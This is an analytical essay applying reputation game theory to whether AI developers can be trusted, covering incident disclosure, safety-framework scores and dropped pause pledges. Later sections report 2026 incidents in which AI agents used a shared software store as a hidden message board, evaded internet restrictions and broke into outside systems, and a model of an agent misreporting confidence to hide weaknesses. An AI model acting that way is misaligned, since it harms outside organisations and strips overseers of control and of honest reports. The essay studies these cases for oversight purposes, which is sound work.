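Students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment earned between $12 and $35 for about an hour and a half. A student loses little money by being generous or careless, so the share of altruists in a laboratory is a poor guide to the share of developers that would give up billions of dollars. The students also knew their payoffs and the number of rounds, while a developer may not know which release will be its last chance to gain from good conduct.

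Groups make most company decisions, and groups may behave more strategically than individuals. Kagel and McGee had teams of two discuss each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The teams defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unravelled faster, although it did not disappear. The teams' conversations showed that they tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that their opponents might plan the same. A board with lawyers and financial advisers might reason further ahead than a pair of students, but it also has to answer to investors.

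In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) ran experiments with commercial bank loan officers and found that pay schemes distorted the officers' judgment and beliefs about loans, even among those with many years of experience. AI developers' staff whose pay depends on a release may likewise sincerely underestimate its risks. The reputation games don't capture this effect, because their players know when they are exploiting someone.

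The biggest difference between these games and AI development may be practice. Subjects' behavior fits the equilibrium best after they have played the whole game many times, but a developer approaches very powerful AI only once. Subjects' first games are therefore a better comparison in this respect, and play in them was much less orderly. In the easy eight-round version, only 57 percent of subjects cooperated in round 1 of their first game, and 26 percent still cooperated in the last round. A developer without practice might misbehave earlier than the theory predicts, or remain cooperative when it could profit from defecting. A regulator would have just as little practice at judging which to expect.

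## Luck, hidden incidents and changes of leadership

In most of the games described so far, observers see what a player did in every round, and the player's motives never change. A regulator usually sees only some of the consequences of an AI developer's conduct, and has to decide whether to trust a company whose leaders, owners and aims may be different in two years.

### What a run without disasters proves

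Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the risk of something that has not yet happened. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of a disaster, and none occurs. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher p, the chance would be below 5 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n.

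For a developer with 30 releases and no disasters, the upper bound on the risk of disaster is about 10 percent per release (9.5 percent without the approximation). The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a disaster in one release out of 11. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 releases without a disaster.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer causes a disaster in 2 percent of its releases and a careful one in 0.5 percent. The careful developer has an 86 percent chance of completing 30 releases without a disaster, and the careless one has a 55 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so 30 clean releases would raise a 12 percent prior probability that the developer is careful to only 18 percent. A single disaster has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which cancels out about 90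 clean releases.

These calculations make AI developers look safer than their records justify, because they treat releases of ever stronger models as repeated trials. The risk may rise with each model. If it grew by 10 percent with each release, 30 clean releases would leave an upper bound of about 29 percent for the 31st. The releases are also not independent, since many are updates of the same underlying model and share its flaws. If 30 releases came from only five models, and either all or none of each model's releases caused an incident, the record would amount to five trials, with an upper bound of 45 percent. Some early releases may not count at all, because a model too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon would not have caused such a disaster however carelessly its developer had tested it.

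Regulators can learn more from near misses, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments, because near misses are more common than disasters. But a developer can often keep a near miss secret.

### When observers see outcomes instead of conduct

Economists call monitoring imperfect when observers see only a noisy signal of what a player did. The following game, adapted from an example by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, shows how this affects a reputation. A developer meets a series of customers, each of whom buys once. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the customer's.

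| | Customer relies on the system | Customer stays cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An opportunist always gains 1 in the current period by cutting corners. A customer does better by relying on the system if the developer is at least 50 percent likely to take care. Customers can see whether an incident occurs, but not whether the developer takes care. Suppose the probability of a period without an incident is 0.9 if the developer takes care and 0.5 if it cuts corners.

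If customers know that the developer is an opportunist, its average payoff in equilibrium is at most 1.75 per period, however patient it is. Customers have to become cautious after some incidents to give the developer a reason to take care, and some of those incidents are just bad luck.

The result changes if customers think there is even a small chance that the developer is committed to taking care. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extended Fudenberg and Levine's earlier result about patient players to this kind of noisy monitoring. An opportunist that is patient enough averages at least nearly 2 in every equilibrium. By taking care every time, it can produce the same frequency of incidents as the committed type, and customers will come to expect care. Bad luck slows this down, but the delay matters little to a patient developer.

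The conditions of the earlier result still apply, and different conduct must also produce different frequencies of outcomes. This extra condition is hard to meet in AI, because if a developer skips a test for a rare danger, outsiders may see no difference for years.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that an opportunist cannot keep such a reputation forever. Their theorem has three main conditions:

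1. Every outcome is possible whatever the player does, so no single outcome proves misconduct.

2. Observers could eventually identify any fixed way of acting from the frequency of outcomes.

3. Observers have a single best response to the committed type's conduct, and an opportunist facing that response would rather act differently.

Under these conditions, if the player is in fact an opportunist, the probability that observers give to the committed type eventually falls to zero. If observers remained unsure forever, the two types would have to produce the same pattern of outcomes, since observers would otherwise tell them apart. But observers who expected the same careful conduct from both types would always rely on the player. An opportunist who knew this would cut corners, so the patterns would differ and observers would eventually tell the types apart.

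A developer with a good reputation can cut corners now and then with little damage to that reputation. Suppose customers are 99 percent sure that the developer is committed to taking care, and think an opportunist would take care 95 percent of the time. They expect incidents in 10 percent of periods from a committed developer and 12 percent from an opportunist. One incident therefore lowers their confidence only from 99 to 98.8 percent. Over a long enough period, however, an opportunist's extra incidents reveal its type. If observers saw every act, a single lapse would expose an opportunist, so it could have a reason to behave well forever.

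The two results are compatible. Fudenberg and Levine fix observers' initial beliefs and consider increasingly patient players, whereas Cripps and colleagues also fix the player's patience and consider what happens as the game continues. An opportunist can therefore profit from its reputation for a long time before losing it. In the example, if it kept cutting corners 5 percent of the time, customers would take about 2,200 periods on average to go from 99 percent sure to 50 percent sure. At one release a month, that is more than 180 years, so the theorem gives regulators little reassurance about the next decade. Cripps and colleagues also extend it, under further conditions, to observers who stay in the game, as a regulator would.

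Whether observers learn from good news or bad news also affects which firms take care. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, found that firms with poor reputations have the most reason to invest in quality when customers learn from good news, while firms with good reputations have the most reason when customers learn from bad news, because they have the most to lose. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes an extreme case in which one breakdown proves that quality is low, and a firm that suffers a breakdown permanently stops investing. The public learns about AI safety mostly from bad news, so a developer that has already lost its good reputation may have little reputational reason to improve.

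### When the right action looks bad

A concern for reputation can also lead a well-meaning player to do the wrong thing. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a relationship in which the wish to look good destroys all the value. Wolitzky explains the model with a car mechanic. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A motorist gains 1 from the right repair and, in this example, loses 2 from the wrong one. A good mechanic shares the motorists' interests, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them.

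Each engine replacement makes the mechanic look worse, and after enough replacements, motorists stop coming. Suppose a good mechanic is one replacement away from that point, and the next car needs a new engine. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic is not the bad type. With these payoffs, a good mechanic prefers the tune-up if they value the next period more than three quarters as much as the present one.

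The motorist can foresee this. A mechanic who does a tune-up whatever the car needs will be wrong half the time, so the motorist stays away. The mechanic then loses customers one engine replacement earlier, and so has the same reason to do an unnecessary tune-up at that earlier point. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the first customer. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a patient mechanic they are not sure about never gets any work, even if they start out almost certain that the mechanic is good.

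Judging AI developers by their incident reports can give them a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a careless developer has a serious incident in half of all quarters and a careful one in a tenth, and both report every incident. An observer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either type will lower the estimated probability that it is careful from 0.5 to 0.17 after a quarter with a report, or raise it to 0.64 after a quarter without one. A careful developer that has an incident can therefore protect its reputation by not reporting it. If every developer does this, observers learn nothing from the absence of reports, and other companies cannot learn from the incidents.

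Warnings about dangerous models resemble the mechanic's engine replacements even more closely. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". A developer that warns for publicity will warn about every model, as the bad mechanic replaces every engine. If the public suspects a sincere developer of doing this, the developer can show that it isn't by keeping quiet about a model that really is dangerous.

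The good mechanic has good aims but still cares about its reputation, so it is not the trustworthy type. A mechanic who always made the right repair, even when it looked bad, would solve the problem if motorists thought such mechanics were common enough. With the payoffs above, a probability of more than one in three is enough, but a very small probability does not help. Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A regulator that deals with a developer for years can tolerate an honest report that looks bad, whereas a customer who buys once has no reason to. Legal protection for self-reporting would serve the same purpose.

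### Incidents that never enter the record

If outsiders hear about only one disaster in four, the upper bound on the chance of disaster per release, after 30 apparently clean releases, rises from 9.5 to 38 percent. For smaller incidents, outsiders often depend on what the developer chooses to test and disclose.

One way to hide a weakness is to avoid situations that would expose it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that states how confident it is before a user decides whether to give it a task. The user learns how well the agent performs only if she gives it the task, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, lose the task and leave no evidence of its weakness. The model concerns AI agents, but a developer could similarly present its reluctance to submit a system for outside testing as caution. The paper also shows that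 honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If users took every report as honest, they would attribute each failure to bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty.

Even a developer that wants to prevent accidents may have a reason to stay silent. Ding models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger in its own system. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it also signals the laboratory's progress to a rival, which may speed up its research to catch up. A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose if the rival does so.

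In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of safety evaluations find a danger, and 70 percent of the laboratories that find one are technically advanced. A warning brings the laboratory a benefit of 4 and a direct loss of between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If the rival responds by speeding up, an advanced laboratory loses a further 3 and any other laboratory a further 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, so an advanced laboratory warns only if its direct loss is below about 2.2, while the others warn if theirs is below about 3.4. As a result, advanced laboratories publish 18 percent of the dangers they find, and the others publish 28 percent.

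Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety. When a laboratory issues no warning, the probability that it has found a danger falls only from 20 percent to about 16 percent. The number of warnings is also a poor guide to a laboratory's attitude to accidents. If two laboratories have the same attitude, the same evidence and a reporting cost of 3, the advanced one stays silent and the other issues a warning. The public record is least complete for the laboratories with the most advanced systems.

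The next table shows the effect of an outside reward that changes how much a warning is worth to the laboratory. In the last row, laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, without the rival seeing the report.

| Value of a public warning | Dangers reported | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.475 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
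| 4 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |

A larger reward produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. When the reward exceeds 4.95, the warnings do more harm than good. Ding assumes that confidential reports protect fewer people than public ones, but the confidential channel still works much better in this example because advanced laboratories can use it to report without alerting their rival.

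Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of accidents when the laboratory's only benefit from warning is fewer accidents. Warning is a burden to the laboratory and provokes a rival, so the laboratory would do it only if the warning prevented more harm than the rival's response would cause. Publicity removes this guarantee because it gives the laboratory another reason to warn. The result also assumes that the laboratory takes into account everyone a faster race would put at risk.

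The model shows that these incentives are coherent but does not measure their strength in practice. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out how much laboratories withhold, Ding recommends comparing their public warnings with confidential evaluation logs that an oversight body or outside evaluator would keep.

### News coverage as a source of reputation

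Journalists can uncover what developers don't disclose. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 2024, when the news site Vox revealed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the terms after the coverage.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulated populations of AI developers and users to study whether the press could replace formal regulation. Both populations gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the most. Developers make either unsafe products or safe ones, which cost more to make. Users may adopt every product, adopt none, pay for a reliable news source that is usually right about a developer, or follow a free source that is right half the time.

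If all users followed a source with accuracy q, a safe developer would win a share q of them and an unsafe one a share 1 − q. Being safe then benefits a developer if it costs less than (2q − 1) times the value of being adopted. A source that guesses (q = 0.5) gives developers no reason to be safe, however little safety costs. In one setting, adoption was worth 0.4 to a developer and safety cost 0.1, so the source would have to be right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

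In the simulations, safety rose and fell in cycles. When most users followed reliable news, developers made safe products. Users then stopped paying for news and adopted every product, so unsafe developers returned until reliable news became worth buying again. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny after a few good years could start the same cycle.

When half of the developers were safe at the start, the cycles continued, but when 45 percent were safe, the population ended up with only unsafe products and no adopters. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6 percent led to this outcome. Smaller simulated populations, in which developers and users occasionally tried a new strategy at random, consistently escaped from it.

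The model treats errors in the news as random. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets may be consistently enthusiastic or hostile, and reading more of the same coverage would not correct such a bias. The model also leaves out harm to people who don't use the product, so users in the model have no reason to punish a developer whose system is safe for them but dangerous to others.

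### When the developer's motives change

Even an accurate record shows only how the developer behaved in the past. Patell and Guest add the type shift problem to their model of two states. One state has convinced its rival that it is restrained, but it may become aggressive, with probability p, before it gains its military advantage. The rival loses c if it starts a preventive war now, and V if the other state later crushes it. The rival keeps the peace only if its expected loss from waiting, pV, is no more than c, so p can be at most c/V. If the rival would lose 10 by going to war and 100 by being crushed, it will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance of a change, even though it is certain of the other state's intentions today.

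A regulator faces a similar limit. If a mistaken approval would do 20 times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the regulator should accept at most a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8 percent, that the developer will turn into an opportunist. If that chance is 2 percent a year and the regulator cannot withdraw its approval, the cumulative chance would exceed the limit in the third year, even if the developer was certainly trustworthy at the start.

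Under the earlier condition for restraint, a developer holds back as long as the gain from an early release, G, is less than its reputational loss, R, plus the weight its leaders and rules give to safety, M. New leaders can lower M without any change in the company's name, products or record. Internal rules may survive a change of chief executive, but a new board can rewrite them. Investors can also lower M if they gain the power to choose the board, or if the company needs their money and they object to delays.

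After a stock-market listing, shareholders who bought for growth may press the company to give safety less weight, which lowers M. Executives whose pay depends on the share price may gain more from an early release, which raises G. But R also rises, because a scandal can cut the share price. A listing can therefore give an opportunist more reason to behave well while making a trustworthy developer less trustworthy. Listed companies must also by law disclose risks to investors, which may make the public record more accurate.

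Growing power may change what people want. Patell and Guest suggest that a rival may expect a state's preferences to become more aggressive as the state nears dominance, partly because no official has ever held that much power. This differs from the power shift problem, in which the motives stay the same but the temptation grows. A developer close to building far more capable systems could face both problems.

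Patell and Guest recommend that states continue diplomacy because regular contact provides fresh evidence about the other side's aims. A regulator could do the equivalent by reviewing a developer whenever its leadership or ownership changes. A new chief executive or a takeover would trigger a review, but a gradual change in what the same leaders want would not.

### Reputations that need renewal

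Old evidence about a developer is worth less if its leadership may have changed since. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that new management takes over without outsiders noticing any difference, and that 12 percent of new managements are trustworthy. A reputation of 0.75 would fall to 0.69 after a year without fresh evidence, and to 0.34 after ten.

The possibility of a change of owner can also keep firms careful. Cripps and colleagues concluded that reputations last only if something keeps renewing observers' uncertainty about which type they are dealing with. Wolitzky describes a model of this kind that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001. In this model, a competent firm can make an effort, which raises the chance of a good product, while an inept firm never does. Customers see only the quality of past products and pay according to the quality they expect. In each period,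 there is some chance that a new owner, competent or inept, replaces the old one.

If owners never change, the firm makes no effort in any equilibrium in which it doesn't randomise. After a long run of good products, one bad product would hardly affect its reputation, so it would stop trying, and customers would foresee this. If a new owner arrives in every period, customers can't learn anything about the present owner from the record, so the firm again has no reason to make an effort. If owners change only occasionally, customers never become completely sure of the firm, so each product continues to affect its reputation. If effort costs the firm little enough, there is then an equilibrium in which a competent firm always makes it. But there is also one in which it never does, because customers don't expect it to.

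In a version of the model where firms can buy and sell brand names, competent newcomers buy names with middling reputations and build them up, while some inept newcomers buy names with excellent reputations and run them down. The buyer of a trusted AI developer would acquire its name along with its staff and models. If regulators kept trusting that name because of the previous owners' conduct, the company would be worth more to an opportunist.

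## What the records of AI developers show so far

Outsiders can judge AI developers by their words, procedures and deeds. Words are published promises and policies. Procedures include tests, audits and channels for staff to report problems. Deeds are what a developer does when safety is expensive or something has gone wrong. Most published scores cover words and procedures, which are easier to compare. Deeds are better evidence of whether a developer is trustworthy, but outsiders often learn of them months later, if at all.

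### Scores for promises and practices

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Apple lowest with 13 percent, and the average was 54 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and 11 scored zero on it.

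The study measures disclosure more than conduct. The researchers used only the companies' own documents and gave a zero wherever they found too little evidence. A company with excellent security would therefore have scored zero for it if it kept the details secret, even though most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also point out that the public can't tell whether the companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments. An opportunistic company loses nothing by promising what it would have done anyway. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since they cover nothing after 2024.

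Many developers have since published safety frameworks, which set out how the company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. In December 2025 researchers scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

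That assessment covers only what companies have said. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its promise. An opportunistic developer can safely make commitments this vague, because nobody could catch it breaking them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers procedures and some deeds. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas. The grades for safety frameworks are based mostly on words, and those for governance mostly on procedures. The grades for current harms draw on safety tests of the models, past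 incidents and military work.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

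The reviewers found that some companies' actions did not match their policies. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, so a different panel might have graded less harshly. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. Four companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers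 had less evidence about them.

The index also shows that a record can lag behind events. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, but Anthropic did not know. OpenAI led in risk assessment, although its AI agents had evaded restrictions on internet access in late May. The reviewers did notice a related weakness at OpenAI, where outsiders finished testing a model only after the company had been using it widely for some time.

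### The pledge to pause

The most demanding promise in the early safety frameworks was to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

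Anthropic had meanwhile widened the exceptions in its policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

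Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general pledge. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also promises a delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. One test of "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

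Other developers made similar changes. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no exception for rivals' behaviour, but since April 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind added a statement in February 2025 that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the statement in September 2025, but can still lower its security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker protection. Meta applies its "critical" threshold only if a threat could not occur without its particular model, so a Meta model could stay below the threshold because a rival's model is equally dangerous. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

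Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests could no longer rule out a serious risk, but passing them did not prove one either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards also seemed beyond what a single company could achieve, since a RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

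Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI similarly argued that its own safeguards can only reduce the overall risk so much when a rival's model has none. It promised to announce any loosening of its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the rival's. According to Williams and colleagues, the other companies gave no detailed justification.

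An exception based on rivals' behaviour is easy to misuse. A developer would have to estimate from outside how dangerous a rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, which companies find difficult even for their own models. Williams and colleagues add that a second unsafe model may increase the danger, because more people use unsafe models or someone can combine the two. If every company has such an exception, one careless developer can give all the others an excuse to lower their standards.

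### Opportunism or new facts?

While the danger was remote, an opportunist would promise to pause, benefit from the good reputation, and withdraw the promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic's timing fits this pattern. It dropped the pledge when some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals pressed ahead, had not yet arisen.

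A trustworthy developer could have done the same if its leaders sincerely believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But it is unclear whether rivals' behaviour was new. Developers were already competing in 2023, and Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the policy that a single company might be unable to provide some later safeguards. It had hoped governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards. The new facts were that governments had not helped and that the tests were less conclusive than Anthropic had expected. A more cautious company would have written these conditions into the original pledge.

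Anthropic may have overstated how binding the pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to change the policy, but readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself not to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. If a company benefits from a promise that sounds firmer than it is, observers should trust its next promise less, whatever its reasons for changing the first.

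Anthropic did make the change openly. It published its reasons, kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund point out that it could instead have kept the pledge and used the existing exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risks. They prefer an open revision to a promise the company would not keep. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it has pushed less for regulation than its argument about rivals implies. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

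Anthropic revised its policy openly, and many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An opportunist might have avoided this reaction by keeping the popular pledge and quietly relying on the exception. Anthropic's openness about the revision is therefore weak evidence in its favour, though its decision to drop the pledge is weak evidence against it.

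Later events show that written pledges are a poor predictor of both good and bad conduct. Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands at considerable risk to its business. In August, OpenAI slowed its training even though it had weakened its own commitments, but only after a serious incident. Both companies have also endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but according to the Future of Life Institute, they would pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

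### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The table lists the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and systems affected | Activity began | Who noticed | Public disclosure |
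|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face and others | July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | September |
| OpenAI: a website | Not stated | Irregular, a testing company, by 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: internet services | After 25 July | UK AI Security Institute, 28 July | 4 August |

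OpenAI had several chances to stop the most serious incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began using a shared software store as a message board in May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. OpenAI reports in its technical account that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

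The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the software store and resumed testing three days later. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

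Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. It told the public on 21 July, eight weeks after its agents first reached the internet. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the incident had affected more outside organisations than the company first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

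The first disclosure is weak evidence of good motives, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. An opportunistic developer would have expected exposure and preferred to make the announcement itself. OpenAI's detailed report in August is stronger evidence, since it revealed missed warnings that outsiders might never have discovered. But OpenAI had allowed two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour, so it might have expected some of the facts to come out.

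Anthropic began looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up by Anthropic and Irregular had left them online. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

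Anthropic's search is some evidence of trustworthiness, because some of these incidents might have stayed secret without it, and an opportunistic developer could have decided not to look. The evidence would have been stronger if Anthropic had searched before any rival disclosed a problem. After OpenAI's announcement, even an opportunist had much more reason to search, because customers and regulators would judge Anthropic harshly if someone else later found the incidents.

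Anthropic's follow-up in September made its record look worse. While collecting test records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier in January, that its first search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner.

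Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

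A company that cared only about its image would have had little reason to volunteer this correction, unless it expected METR to reach the same conclusion. Outside investigators therefore improve the record but make it harder to infer a developer's motives from its candour. The correction also shows why a developer's first account of an incident deserves caution, even when the developer is trying to be honest.

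Outside testers caught another incident much faster. OpenAI (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, detected unusual data transfers three days after starting a test and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 unauthorised events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

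The incidents are stronger evidence about competence than about motives. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably contain or monitor their own models, but no one has shown that either company knowingly let its models attack outsiders. The number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. A developer that has disclosed none may have better controls or may not have searched its records.

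### An alleged breach of California's law

California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that the dispute concerns a framework OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

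OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of these risks. It did publish assessments under an older framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI's own incident had just illustrated.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new one explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing the tiers. Even if the allegation is correct, the motive is uncertain. The omission might be carelessness, since publishing four ratings takes little effort. But an opportunistic company would have a reason to avoid assigning tiers, because each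 one commits it to particular safeguards, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size.

### How strongly the evidence separates the types

The next table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest. The probabilities are assumptions, and an observer who disagrees can substitute others. Some kinds of good conduct have probabilities below 1 because a trustworthy developer may lack competence or judge a situation differently. Each row starts from a 12 percent probability that the developer is trustworthy.

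| Conduct | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if opportunist | Likelihood ratio | Probability of trustworthiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 12.6% |
| Disclosing an incident the victim has already announced | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 13.2% |
| Omitting ratings that its own framework requires | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 8.3% |
| Giving outside investigators wide access | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 17.0% |
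| Dropping a pledge to pause before it takes effect | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 7.9% |
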